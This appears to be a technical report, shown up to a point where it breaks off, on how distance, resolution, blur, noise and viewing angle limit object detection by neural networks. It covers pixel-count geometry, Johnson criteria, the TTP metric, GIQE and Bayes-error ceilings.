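# Performance bounds for AI perception systems: setting operating limits by range, resolution and viewpoint

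## What distance, resolution and viewing angle do to an image

A learned perception system is a program, now usually a neural network, that engineers train on labelled images until it can find objects in new ones, such as pedestrians ahead of a car, a runway in front of an aircraft or a missing hiker under a drone. Its performance depends on how the object appears in the image, which changes with the distance, the camera and the viewing angle. If a camera system finds nearly every pedestrian at 30 metres, that result doesn't establish that a car can rely on it at 100 metres, because a pedestrian at 100 metres covers far fewer pixels, and simple geometry is enough to calculate how many fewer.

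### Pixels on target

An object in front of a lens and its image behind the lens form two similar triangles. The height of the image divided by the focal length therefore equals the height of the object divided by its distance. If both the image and the focal length are in pixels instead of millimetres, the rule reads:

pixels on target = focal length in pixels × object size ÷ distance

"Pixels on target" is an object's size in an image, measured in pixels. That size can be a height, a width or an area, so a figure is hard to interpret unless the measure is given.

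The focal length in pixels follows from the width of the image and the field of view. Take a camera with 1,920 pixels across 60 degrees. A point at the edge of the picture lies 30 degrees off the centre line and lands 960 pixels from the centre, so the focal length is 960 ÷ tan 30°, or about 1,663 pixels. Call this the example camera. For a person 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide it gives:

| Distance | Height | Width | Area | Pixels per metre |
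|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 94 px | 28 px | about 2,610 px | 55 |
| 50 m | 57 px | 17 px | about 940 px | 33 |
| 100 m | 28 px | 8 px | about 235 px | 17 |
| 200 m | 14 px | 4 px | about 59 px | 8 |

When the distance doubles, a person's height and width in pixels each halve, so their area in the image falls to a quarter. At 100 metres, the person's height in pixels is 70% smaller than at 30 metres, and their area is 91% smaller.

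The same arithmetic reproduces a rule in *Pedestrian Detection*, the paper by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues that introduced the Caltech benchmark of labelled street video. Their camera had 480 pixels over a vertical field of 27 degrees, which gives a focal length of about 1,000 pixels. For a person 1.8 m tall, this yields the paper's estimate that distance in metres is roughly 1,800 divided by height in pixels. They sorted pedestrians into near (80 pixels or taller), medium (30 to 80) and far (30 or shorter), partly with driving in mind. At 55 km/h, a car would reach an 80-pixel person in 1.5 seconds and a 30-pixel person in 4 seconds.

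On the example camera, the near class ends at about 35 metres and the far class begins at about 94, so the opening question is whether a result from the near class carries over to the far one. For older detectors it did not. *Too Far to See?* (2017) cites a detector with an average miss rate of 3.3% on near pedestrians and 60.5% on medium and far ones. Two years later, the best miss rates by any method on the same benchmark were nearly 0% for near pedestrians, 23% for medium and 60% for far, according to *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (2020). These numbers are not a reliable guide to current networks, but miss rates rise with distance, as we would expect from the table above.

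Focal length alone is a poor guide to how many pixels tall an object will appear, because the size of the sensor's pixels also matters. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, describe a driving dataset with paired thermal and colour images. They calculate how tall a 1.75 m adult appears at 50 metres, a distance they derive from American rules on automatic emergency braking. With a 14 mm focal length, the adult is 28.8 pixels tall on one thermal sensor and 40.8 on the other, which has smaller pixels. A child one metre tall is 16.5 and 23.3 pixels tall, respectively. More than 35% of the people labelled in their test images are 29 pixels tall or shorter.

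The lens and the detector's input size also affect how many pixels tall a person appears at a given distance. On the same 1,920-pixel sensor, a lens with a 30-degree field has a focal length of about 3,583 pixels, which makes the person at 100 metres 61 pixels tall instead of 28 but halves the view. Many detectors also shrink each frame before processing it. If the software reduces the 1,920 pixels to 640, the person who was 28 pixels tall is only 9 pixels tall when the image enters the network.

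### Looking down, and looking from the side

The ground is at a roughly constant distance from a camera on a drone or satellite, so users quote the ground sample distance (GSD), the length on the ground that one pixel covers. Lin (2024) defines it more exactly as the separation between the centres of two adjacent samples. For a camera pointing straight down, GSD is height above ground divided by focal length in pixels. At 100 metres, the example camera has a GSD of 6 cm, so a 4.5 m car is 75 pixels long. At 400 metres, the GSD is 24 cm and the car is 19 pixels long.

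Tilting the camera makes this worse in two ways. At 45 degrees, the ground at the centre of the image is 1.4 times as far away, and it slopes away from the line of sight. From 100 metres up, one pixel there now covers 8.5 cm across the view and 12 cm along it, a difference that a single GSD for the image doesn't show.

Upright objects, by contrast, look tallest from the side and shorter as the camera climbs. From 60 degrees above the horizontal, a standing person's 1.7 m counts for only about 0.85 m in the formula, and from directly overhead only the head and shoulders are visible. The appearance of long objects changes even more. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), a survey of military work on spotting targets, cites a 1972 finding that the ratio between the visible dimensions of one ship ranged from 1.2 to 14.6 depending on the angle.

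Geometry explains only part of the effect of viewpoint. A person seen from above looks smaller but also has a different shape, and a network trained on street-level pictures may not recognize that shape however many pixels it covers. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, documentation for a software toolkit that simulates image degradation, lists a look angle unlike the training data as a separate risk.

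### Why a pixel count is not resolution

The formula gives the number of samples that fall on an object. Resolution is the finest detail that survives in those samples, and it can be much coarser than the pixel spacing. Lin (2025) compares two generations of commercial satellite images by how wide a thin line appears after the imaging system blurs it. The line is about 1.4 m wide in the older images, which have 1 m pixels, and about 2.0 m wide in the newer ones, which have 0.7 m pixels. Choosing between them by GSD alone would therefore favor the less detailed images.

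Image quality can drop without any change in the number of pixels on the target. An out-of-focus lens, a vibrating platform or turbulent air that bends the light can blur the image. Noise hides faint contrasts in poor light, haze lowers the contrast between an object and its background, and video compression smears fine texture.

How much they matter for a neural network is visible in an experiment from camera design. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, simulated about 5,000 city scenes, passed them through simulated cameras, and trained a car detector afresh for each camera. They then recorded the distance at which average precision, a score that combines hits and false alarms, fell to 0.5. With the field of view fixed and the pixel size varied from 6 to 1.5 micrometres, that distance went from 55 to 110 metres. The smallest pixels put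 four times as many samples across each car as the largest, yet the range only doubled. If the number of pixels were all that counted, it should have quadrupled. (One likely reason is that a smaller pixel catches less light.)

In a second experiment, pixel size stayed constant and exposure time varied. In a dark scene, the best exposure gave a range of about 130 metres and a badly chosen one gave 35 metres or less, although a car at a given distance covered the same number of pixels at either exposure.

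The surveillance industry's international standard, IEC 62676-4, sets pixel densities for various tasks, in pixels per metre at the object. The 2014 edition set 250 pixels per metre for "identify", meaning identification beyond reasonable doubt. In Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* (2025), the new edition's project lead explains that this figure dated from analogue television and did not account for low light, noise or compression. Axis Communications' *From DORI to Visual Performance in IEC 62676-4:2025* lists the new levels, which run from 20 pixels per metre for "overview" to 1,500 for "scrutinize". A density of 250 is now labelled only "characterize". The example camera delivers 250 pixels per metre out to 6.7 metres and 1,500 out to 1.1 metres.

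Pixel counts remain useful because they are easy to compute before anyone builds or flies anything. But they set only an upper limit on detail, and rules of thumb based on them are unreliable outside the conditions they were derived for. Sjaardema and colleagues complain that engineers remember that detection takes "four pixels on target" but forget the conditions under which that held. Models of image quality, which predict usable range, account for the blur and noise that pixel counts leave out.

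### What counts as finding something

The amount of detail an image needs depends on the task. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) reviews four decades of US Army research and distinguishes three levels of task. Detection means telling that an object of interest is present. Recognition means telling its class, such as a tank rather than a truck. Identification means telling which member of the class it is, such as an M60 tank rather than an M48. A range limit for one level does not hold for the next. Computer-vision researchers use "detection" more loosely. Their detectors output a class label along with a location, so a network that "detects pedestrians" is already doing some recognition in the Army's sense.

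For each image, a detector produces a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, such as 0.83 for a box around a cyclist. The engineer sets a decision threshold, and the system reports only boxes that score above it. The system would report the cyclist's box at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

Recall is the share of objects present that the system reports. If it reports 180 of 200 pedestrians, recall is 90% and the miss rate is 10%. A false alarm is a report of an object that isn't there, such as a "pedestrian" that is actually a post box. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms, so a claim of 90% recall means little without the threshold and false alarm rate that go with it. Testers therefore sweep the threshold across its range and plot the miss rate against false alarms per image, as *Exploring Human Vision Driven Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2015)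 does. Distant objects look small and faint and tend to get lower scores, so a threshold that suits 30 metres may discard most of what the network finds at 100 metres.

Evaluators also have to decide whether a reported box is in the right place. They usually measure this by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the reported box and the true box divided by the total area the two cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. Liu and colleagues follow a common rule of accepting a box if its IoU is 0.5 or above.

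Under that rule, the same error in pixels matters more for distant objects. Suppose the reported box is the right size but two pixels too far to the left. At 50 metres, where the person is 17 pixels wide on the example camera, the IoU is 15/19, or 0.79, and the box counts as a hit. At 200 metres, the person is 4 pixels wide and the IoU is 2/6, or 0.33, so the same error produces both a miss and a false alarm. Such a miss may not matter for a car that only needs to detect that somebody is ahead, but a two-pixel error can matter a great deal for a landing system that works out its position from the corners of a runway.

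### Envelope, design domain, ceiling and floor

With these measures, a test can support a statement such as "recall of at least 95% up to 60 metres, in daylight, with the camera at bumper height". Together, such statements define the operating envelope, the set of conditions in which a system has been shown to perform well enough for its task. Conditions interact, so an envelope is seldom a list of separate limits. For example, the same system may meet its recall target up to 60 metres by day but only up to 25 metres at dusk.

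The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work, as its maker documents them or a regulator requires. Car makers introduced the term. Some of the written requirements for road vehicles are now international. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first worldwide regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validation.

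*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea of an operational design domain (ODD) to aviation, where the flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and speed, is a long-established case. Its worked example shows that an ODD can include conditions for which there is too little data and exclude conditions that occur in operation. A learned function for take-off is specified for altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above, at speeds up to Mach 0.4. The engineers have too little data from airfields below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and up. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so real operation can also fall outside the specification.

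A sensor's advertised range is weaker evidence than either. It is often calculated from the pixel formula alone, which doesn't account for the detector, the weather or the false alarm rate. In an example from Axis Communications, a thermal camera with a 60 mm lens makes a person "recognizable" at 300 metres because 6 pixels fall across a dimension of 0.75 m. That is 8 pixels per metre, which this report's example camera reaches at 208 metres, where the person is 14 pixels tall.

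A performance ceiling is an upper bound on what any system could do with the information in an image. A face is about 16 cm wide, so at 200 metres it covers little more than one pixel on the example camera. No amount of training will let a network tell two strangers apart by their faces in a single frame at that distance, so this use can be ruled out without a test. A high ceiling is not enough to approve a use, however, because a given network may perform far below it.

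A performance floor is a lower bound on how well a particular system performs under stated conditions, with a stated statistical confidence. That confidence applies to the test result and is unrelated to the scores the system gives its detection boxes. A floor above what the task needs can justify a use. A low floor does not prove that the system is poor, because a short test can also produce one.

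At 100 metres, the pedestrian on the example camera is 28 pixels tall. Dollár and colleagues found that human performance drops noticeably when pedestrians are shorter than about 30 pixels, but does not fall to zero. The image therefore still contains usable information, and the ceiling does not rule out using the system at this distance. However, the tests at 30 metres do not establish a floor at 100. Until someone tests the system at 100 metres, or at an equivalent size and image quality, relying on it at that distance is unjustified, and the car needs a fallback, which is a simpler method or an action such as driving more slowly.

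## Predicting usable range from image quality

Testing a detector with every candidate camera, at every distance and in all weather conditions, is expensive, and engineers often have to choose a camera before the detector exists. A formula that predicted range from a camera's properties would save much of that work. Since the late 1950s, military engineers have built models of this kind for night-vision equipment. The models predict how far away a person watching a screen can detect, recognize or identify a vehicle, and they work fairly well for the average of many observers and many vehicles. It is less clear whether they work for neural networks, partly because much of each model describes the human eye.

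### Johnson's line pairs

In 1958 John Johnson, of the US Army's night-vision laboratory, published experiments in which observers used image intensifiers, devices that amplify faint light, to view scale models of military vehicles and charts of alternating light and dark bars. How well observers did with the vehicles depended on how fine a bar pattern they could make out at the same contrast, so Johnson used bars as the unit for both.

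One light bar and one dark bar make a line pair, or cycle. The number of cycles on an object is:

N = finest visible pattern (cycles per milliradian) × object size (metres) ÷ distance (kilometres)

A milliradian is the angle that one metre covers at one kilometre. "Object size" is usually the smallest dimension in view, such as a tank's height or a person's width. Johnson's criteria are the values of N at which observers succeed half the time. The table gives these values as Sjaardema and colleagues report them, then applies them to the example camera (1,920 pixels across 60 degrees) and a person half a metre wide.

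| Task | Cycles for 50% success | Pixels needed, at least | Distance on the example camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 2 | 416 m |
| Orientation (which way it faces) | 1.4 ± 0.35 | 2.8 | 297 m |
| Recognition | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 8 | 104 m |
| Identification | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 12.8 | 65 m |

Each cycle needs at least two pixels, one for the light bar and one for the dark. The distances are therefore best cases that assume a perfect lens, a high-contrast scene and a person no harder to make out than Johnson's average vehicle. The popular rule of "four pixels on target" is probably the table's detection criterion of one cycle, or two pixels, in each direction.

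A 50% success rate is of little use to a car. In 1974 Lawson and Johnson published an equation that extends the criteria to other success rates, and Sjaardema and colleagues give its usual form:

P = r^E ÷ (1 + r^E), where r = N ÷ N50 and E = 2.7 + 0.7r

N50 is the criterion from the table, and P is the chance of success for an observer with unlimited time to look. In clear air, N is inversely proportional to distance, so halving the 50% distance makes r equal to 2. Then E is 4.1, r^E is 17.1, and P is 17.1 ÷ 18.1, or about 95%. Doubling the 50% distance makes r equal to 0.5 and E equal to 3.05, so P is about 11%. On the example camera, observers who recognize half the people at 104 metres should recognize about 95% at 52 metres and 11% at 208 metres.

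### From the bench to the field

Ratches and colleagues describe a chain of calculations that the Army built around these criteria for thermal cameras, which form images from heat. An engineer starts with the temperature difference between the target and its background, subtracts what the air absorbs along the way, and looks up the finest bar pattern that observers can resolve at the remaining difference. That pattern gives N, which gives the probability. The look-up curve comes from a bench test in which a technician lowers the temperature difference between the bars and their surroundings until an observer can no longer see four separate bars, then raises it until they reappear.

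The model was attractive because a simple test on the production line could replace a costly field trial. Ratches and colleagues put the error in its predicted range at about 20%. They add that observers in the underlying trials were told to respond only when very confident, which kept false alarms extremely rare. The curves therefore correspond to a detector operating at a single, high decision threshold.

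N50 is the weak point in these predictions because its measured value varies widely between tests. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment in which N50 for detection rose from 0.5 cycles in a plain scene to 2.5 in a cluttered one. They also cite a 1998 compilation of field tests in which it varied from 0.75 to 4.1 cycles across 24 infrared tests and from 0.72 to 11.7 across eight visible-light tests. The tests differed in their observers, targets, time limits and terrain. Predicted range is inversely proportional to N50, so an engineer who used a value from the wrong end of the visible-light results could be wrong by a factor of 16.

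### The TARGAC test

In *Target Acquisition*, Valeton and Bijl (1994) of the TNO institute in the Netherlands measured the error in such predictions by comparing human performance with the output of TARGAC, a US Army model that combined target, weather and camera data. They used thermal images of vehicles 1 to 4 km away, taken during a NATO field trial in France. Twenty-four observers viewed 811 images, each with a single target, and named what they saw. The study covered recognition and identification but not detection.

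The weather during the trial was so good that the atmosphere hardly mattered. TARGAC's predictions depended mainly on target size and the camera's resolution limit, which makes the study a fairly pure test of Johnson's idea. On average, observers recognized vehicles at 1.8 times the predicted distance. In 95% of individual cases, the ratio of actual to predicted distance was between 0.9 and 3.6. Observers recognized some targets at 4 km but failed to recognize others at 1 km.

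Multiplying every prediction by 1.8 corrects the average error but not the spread. The true range for a given target can still be anywhere from half to twice the corrected prediction. On the probability curve, those limits mean that at a distance where the model predicts a 50% chance of success, the actual chance could be 11% for one vehicle and 95% for another. A newer version of the model, which included vertical as well as horizontal resolution, reduced the average error from a factor of 1.8 to about 1.3 but did not change the spread.

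Even for the averages, this is hard to reconcile with the 20% error that Ratches and colleagues report. They say that an expert often had to choose N50 for the task, which may explain part of the difference. There is no disagreement about individual targets, because they state that the model does not predict success with a specific vehicle.

Some of the spread came from the observers. People of equal skill reported targets at very different distances because some waited until they were sure. When the experimenters forced them to choose, many gave correct answers well beyond their usual reporting distance. Observers also named vehicles more easily when they had watched them approach than when the vehicles appeared without warning. The corresponding factors in a detector are its decision threshold and whether it uses one frame or a whole video, and a resolution figure includes neither.

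### Why TTP replaced the criteria

In *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance* (2004), Army modellers Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers call Johnson's criteria "fundamentally flawed" because the criteria depend only on the finest visible bar pattern. Two cameras that stop resolving the bars at the same fineness get the same predicted range, even if one shows all the coarser detail with far more contrast.

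For decades this did little harm, because a camera with a finer limit generally had better contrast at every scale too. *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004) explains why that stopped being true. In a digital camera, the finest visible pattern mostly depends on pixel spacing. Digital sharpening makes details easier to see, but Johnson's measure could not predict the benefit. In noisy images, observers needed more cycles than the criteria allowed, so the predicted ranges for poor conditions were too long. In an example from Ratches and colleagues, the old model predicted that observers could find targets with a contrast of 0.002, while the Army's war games required more than 0.02.

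The replacement, the targeting task performance (TTP) metric, adds up contrast across all the patterns an observer can see:

V = (object size ÷ distance) × ∫ √(C ÷ CTF(ξ)) dξ

Here C is the object's contrast with its background, ξ is the fineness of a pattern in cycles per unit of angle, and CTF(ξ) is the faintest contrast an observer can make out through the camera and its display at that fineness. The integral covers every visible pattern. The square root equals 1 at the finest visible pattern, where the object has just enough contrast, and is larger at coarser patterns, where it has more than enough. If the root were 1 throughout, V would equal Johnson's N. If an object instead has four times the contrast it needs over the coarser half of the patterns and just enough over the rest, V is 1.5 times N, although N is the same in both cases.

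The probability of success is calculated from V using a curve of the same shape as before, with a new exponent, 1.51 + 0.24(V ÷ V50). The change matters when a high success rate is needed. Observers reach 95% success at 49% of the 50% distance under Johnson's curve, but at 29% under the TTP curve. If they succeed half the time at 200 metres, the 95% distance is 98 metres under Johnson's curve and 57 metres under TTP. Some of that gap may come from lucky guesses, for which TTP makes an explicit correction. Extrapolating from a 50% range to a safety requirement is therefore risky, because the result depends heavily on the exponent.

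TTP is more accurate, but it needs more inputs. Sjaardema and colleagues note that V50 has no standard value and that engineers have to find it by experiment for each combination of system, scene and target. CTF also includes the eye's sensitivity and the display's brightness. A neural network has no eye and uses no display, so a version for networks would need something else in place of these.

### Rating images from above

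Analysts of aerial and satellite photographs use the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which dates from 1974 and grades an image from 0 to 9 by what an analyst could do with it. An image rated 0 is useless because of blur, noise or obstruction, and one rated 9 shows objects at the scale of centimetres. According to *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error* (2019), a highly trained specialist assigns the grade, and the scale contains no formula linking the grade to resolution.

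The General Image Quality Equation (GIQE) fills that gap. Engineers fitted it to analysts' ratings so that they could predict the grade of a camera that nobody had built yet. Version 5 reads:

NIIRS = A0 + A1 log GSD + A2 [1 − exp(A3 ÷ SNR)] log RER + A4 log(RER)^4 + A5 ÷ SNR

GSD is the ground sample distance, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, and RER, the relative edge response, measures how sharply the image renders an edge. The A's are fitted constants. Because GSD enters as a logarithm, halving it from 40 cm to 20 cm changes the grade as much as halving it from 20 cm to 10 cm, if nothing else changes. The edge terms account for cases like Lin's pair of satellites, where the images with smaller pixels were blurrier.

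### Do the models carry over to networks?

Rules of thumb for target-recognition software suggest that one correction factor is not enough to convert human ranges into machine ranges, as it would be if a network behaved like a slightly worse observer. These rules specify the area in pixels that a tank-sized target must cover. The table converts each area to cycles, by taking its square root and allowing two pixels per cycle, and compares the results with the criteria of ACQUIRE, the Army's two-dimensional update of Johnson's model.

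| Task | Rule for software | In cycles | Human observers, 50% | Human observers, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50–70 px | 3.5–4.2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Classification | 150 px | 6.1 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Recognition | 250 px | 7.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Identification | 350 px | 9.4 | 6.0 | 12.2 |

The software rules give no success rate for the pixel counts described as "adequate", so either the 50% or the 95% human column could be the fair comparison. With either column, the ratio of software to human requirements depends on the task. Software needs about five times as many cycles as the 50% column for detection, but only 1.6 times as many for identification. Compared with the 95% column, it needs more cycles for detection and fewer for identification.

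Experiments give a better answer than rules of thumb. In *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Jaffe, Zelinski and Sakla of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked whether the best camera for an analyst is also the best for a network. They took 1,000 satellite images from each of 35 classes, such as race tracks and crop fields, and simulated how different telescopes would have recorded each one from 500 km up. A longer focal length gives a finer GSD but less light per pixel, which makes the image noisier, so an intermediate focal length works best. They retrained a network for each simulated telescope and scored how well it retrieved images of the same class.

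Optical Q is the ratio of the blur from the telescope's aperture to the width of a pixel, and it rises in proportion to focal length. The networks did best at an average Q of 0.48, but GIQE predicted an optimum of 0.84. For a given aperture, an engineer who used the equation would have chosen a focal length about 1.75 times too long for the networks. Three of the four network designs in the study did best at the same focal length, and the fourth did best at one close to it.

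The best focal length also depended on the class, from 0.3 m for swimming pools (a GSD of 10 m at that altitude and pixel size) to 0.8 m for solar farms (3.75 m). Counting line pairs would predict the reverse, since a pool is much smaller than a solar farm and should need finer pixels. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that the network was recognizing pools by their bright blue color, which is still visible with coarse pixels, and solar farms by their grid pattern, which needs finer ones.

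Training also affected the optimal Q. A network trained only on everyday photographs peaked at a Q of 0.83, almost exactly where GIQE did, but its retrieval score was below 0.05. Retraining on satellite images raised the score to between 0.21 and 0.26 and moved the optimum to 0.48, so the network no longer matched GIQE, the equation based on human judgments.

The study acknowledges that GIQE version 5 is meant for a Q between 1 and 2, and that nearly all of the simulated telescopes were below 1. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from using the equation outside its range. The study's conclusion that existing satellites are "non-optimally" designed for networks goes further than this evidence allows, though the variation between classes does not depend on GIQE.

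### Refitting the equation

A human-based equation can fail in its constants or its form. *Understanding Image Quality for Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision* (Bergstrom, 2023) examined the form by degrading images in resolution, blur and noise, measuring how networks performed, and fitting equations to the results. GIQE's form could describe the networks' performance, but other equations with no history in image analysis generally did as well or better. *Image quality and object detection performance* (Bergstrom and Messinger, 2024) applied the same approach to object detectors, comparing those trained only on good images with those trained further on degraded ones.

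That makes a compact summary of test results possible, but the tests are still needed because the constants come from them. Bergstrom also found that networks perform badly on kinds of distortion that were absent from their training, but still perform well on poor images after suitable training. Two copies of one detector, using the same camera, can therefore have different ranges if they were trained differently. This may be why *A bound on performance for object detection and classification for machine learning* (2024) calls the link between NIIRS and machine performance "tenuous" at best and proposes instead to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach.

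Work from 2026 shows how irregular the response can be. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) reports a test of three small ship detectors intended for use on board satellites. The experimenters started with 47 scenes containing more than 24,000 labelled ships, at a GSD of 50 cm. They resampled the scenes to 100 and 200 cm, added controlled amounts of blur and noise, and retrained each detector for each setting. These are the average precision scores at 200 cm, with a box counting as correct at an IoU of 0.5:

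| Image condition | NanoDet | YOLOv5s | YOLOX-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.246 | 0.320 | 0.301 |
| Severe blur | 0.229 | 0.256 | 0.286 |
| Severe noise | 0.193 | 0.227 | 0.241 |
| Both | 0.131 | 0.166 | 0.168 |

Noise and blur together did the most damage, and Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1997 study that found the same for human observers. Neither was consistently worse on its own. At 200 cm, severe noise hurt every detector more than severe blur did, but at 100 cm YOLOX-S lost more to blur. Moderate degradation sometimes improved scores. For example, NanoDet at 100 cm scored 0.271 on the standard images and 0.296 on noisier ones. The experimenters trained each detector only once per setting, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 may be due to chance.

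Only GSD had a consistent effect. Going from 100 to 200 cm lowered the score of YOLOv5s by 6.7 points on average and that of YOLOX-S by 5.0. Bergstrom found nearly the opposite, with performance declining smoothly with blur and noise but showing little sensitivity to resolution under a range of conditions. Object size may explain the difference. A 10-metre boat is only five pixels long at 200 cm, whereas an object that fills much of the frame can lose half its resolution and still be obvious. If so, results from large objects are a poor guide to performance at long range, where objects appear small.

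### Single numbers for a whole camera

Some engineers hope to describe a camera with a single number. A common candidate is Fλ/d, the focal ratio of the lens times the wavelength of the light, divided by the width of a detector element. It is essentially the same quantity as optical Q. An F/2 lens in green light (0.55 micrometres) with 3-micrometre pixels has a value of 0.37, while an F/1 thermal camera at 10 micrometres with 12-micrometre pixels has 0.83. *Imaging system performance based upon Fλ/d* (2007) compares three models for human viewers and finds a transition between 0.41 and 1.0 in all of them. Pixel size limits performance below the transition, and optical blur limits it above.

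In *Fλ/d as a predictor of image classification algorithm performance*, Hixson, Teaney and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to neural networks. They trained two versions of the YOLO detector, YOLO_v3 and YOLO_v10, on a public set of images from the thermal-camera maker Teledyne FLIR. They then degraded the test images to simulate Fλ/d values from 0.339 to 7.98 and related each value to the probability of detection. Detection can drop because the degraded images contain less information, but also because they look unlike anything in the training set, which was not degraded. Jaffe's team avoided this mismatch between training and test images by retraining for each camera. A manufacturer that trains on images from its own camera should expect a curve closer to those from retrained networks.

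Another candidate is Shannon information capacity, the most information a camera can transmit given its blur and noise. *Information Capacity as a Predictor of Perception Performance* (2026) examines it for automated driving, with co-authors from the car supplier Valeo and the image-testing company Imatest. The measure has the advantage of leaving the human eye out of the calculation. But it describes only the camera, so two networks using the same camera would get the same figure.

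### Using a model to plan the tests

Range models are most dependable for comparing cameras when one camera is at least as good as the other in every respect. If blur and noise are equal, the camera with more pixels on the target should give both people and networks a longer range. The size of the gain is less certain. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, range grew more slowly than the number of pixels across a car. When a design improves one quality at the expense of another, such as using finer pixels that collect less light, the models may even rank the cameras in the wrong order. The Livermore team faced this trade-off, and the equation for human viewers ranked a different telescope first from the one that suited the networks. Simulating the images from each camera and training the detector on them is safer in such cases.

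A model can also help in choosing test distances. For the pedestrian on the example camera, Johnson's criterion puts 50% recognition at 104 metres. If the error is as large as in the TARGAC test after correction, the true figure could be from about 50 to 200 metres, so most of the test distances belong in that interval. The distance for 95% success could be much shorter, around 30 metres according to the TTP curve, so the test also needs plenty of pedestrians at close range.

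The prediction cannot replace those tests, because its most important input, the network's own N50 or V50, has to be measured. The measured value applies only to one trained version of the network and one kind of object and background. The human models also describe an average over many observers, who make different mistakes. A fleet of cars running the same network has, in effect, a single observer, so if one car misses a pedestrian at 60 metres, the others are likely to miss that pedestrian in the same conditions. Retraining can change which pedestrians the network misses and how far away it can detect them, but it does not change the camera's figures or any range calculated from them alone.

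## When the image holds too little information

Retraining can extend a network's range, but only up to the limit set by the information in the image. The easiest limits to calculate come from geometry.

Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, calculated whether a drone could spot grape disease from lesions a few millimetres wide. At a height of 30 metres, a 48-megapixel camera with a 6.7 mm lens covers 5.33 mm per pixel, so a 5 mm lesion is 0.94 pixels wide. Wang's target is a width of 32 pixels, because the widely used COCO benchmark counts anything under 32 × 32 pixels as small, and detectors do much worse on small objects. In Wang's tests on close-up photographs, average precision was about 0.17 for small objects and 0.59 for large ones. The table extends Wang's figures to other heights and lenses.

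| Camera and height | Width of a 5 mm lesion |
|---|---|
| 6.7 mm lens at 30 m | 0.94 px |
| 43 mm telephoto at 30 m | 3.0 px |
| 6.7 mm lens at 0.88 m | 32 px |
| 43 mm telephoto at 2.8 m | 32 px |
| 460 mm lens on the telephoto's sensor at 30 m | 32 px |

None of the options in the last three rows of the table is practical for a whole vineyard. At 0.88 metres, each photograph covers 1.26 by 0.94 metres, and a hectare needs about 140,000 overlapping photographs. With the 460 mm lens, the drone can stay at 30 metres, but each 12-megapixel photograph covers only about 0.3 square metres.

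An object smaller than a pixel can still show up in an image if it contrasts enough with its background, so Wang's conclusion that it gives a detector no usable information is too strong. A star is far smaller than a pixel but appears in a photograph because it is brighter than the sky. A dark lesion 0.94 pixels wide would likewise darken a pixel or two, but so would a speck of soil or a small shadow, and the image doesn't show the shape that might have distinguished them. A detector's performance ceiling therefore depends on whether different things produce the same image, which a pixel count measures only roughly.

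### Bayes error

Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, one that knows exactly how often each class produces each image. Such a classifier always picks the likelier class, and it is wrong whenever the true class was the less likely one. For two classes:

Bayes error = average over all images x of min[P(class 1 given x), P(class 2 given x)]

The highest accuracy any classifier can reach is one minus the Bayes error. The Bayes error is zero if the two classes never produce the same image. If the classes are equally common and any given image is equally likely to come from either, it is 50%, and the classifier can only guess. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) proves that the Bayes error of two equally common classes is half the overlap of their distributions.

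Suppose a camera checks spots on leaves, and half of the spots contain a lesion. A healthy pixel has an average brightness of 100, a lesion lowers one pixel's average to 60, and every pixel has random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The best rule is to report a lesion whenever the pixel is below 80. This rule is wrong only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens 2.3% of the time.

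If blur spreads the lesion evenly over four pixels, each pixel drops by 10. The best classifier adds the four pixel values. The total drop is still 40, but the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 20, so the classes are two standard deviations apart instead of four.

| Lesion spread over | Separation, in standard deviations | Bayes error | Best recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
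| 1 pixel | 4 | 2.3% | 95% |
| 4 pixels | 2 | 15.9% | 37% |
| 16 pixels | 1 | 30.9% | 9% |

The last column gives the highest recall available if the system may raise a false alarm on 1% of healthy spots. For a detector, this is usually a more useful ceiling than the Bayes error, which depends on how common each class is. If only one spot in 100 had a lesion, a classifier that never reported any would be wrong 1% of the time, so the Bayes error could not exceed 1%, however bad the blur.

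Some blurs completely erase the difference between two scenes, even without noise. *Multiscale Super Resolution without Image Priors* (Fu, Litterio and colleagues, 2026) gives a 4 × 4 pattern of light and dark pixels in which every 2 × 2 block has the same total as a block of uniform grey. A camera with pixels twice as wide records the same image for the pattern and the grey, so no network can do better than guess which one it was.

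### Estimating the ceiling from data

Nobody knows the true distributions for real photographs, so engineers estimate the Bayes error from labelled samples. They usually first pass each image through a network that turns it into a list of numbers, called features. Similar images get similar features. *Performance Limits*, from the documentation for the data-testing toolkit DataEval, describes two estimators that use these features.

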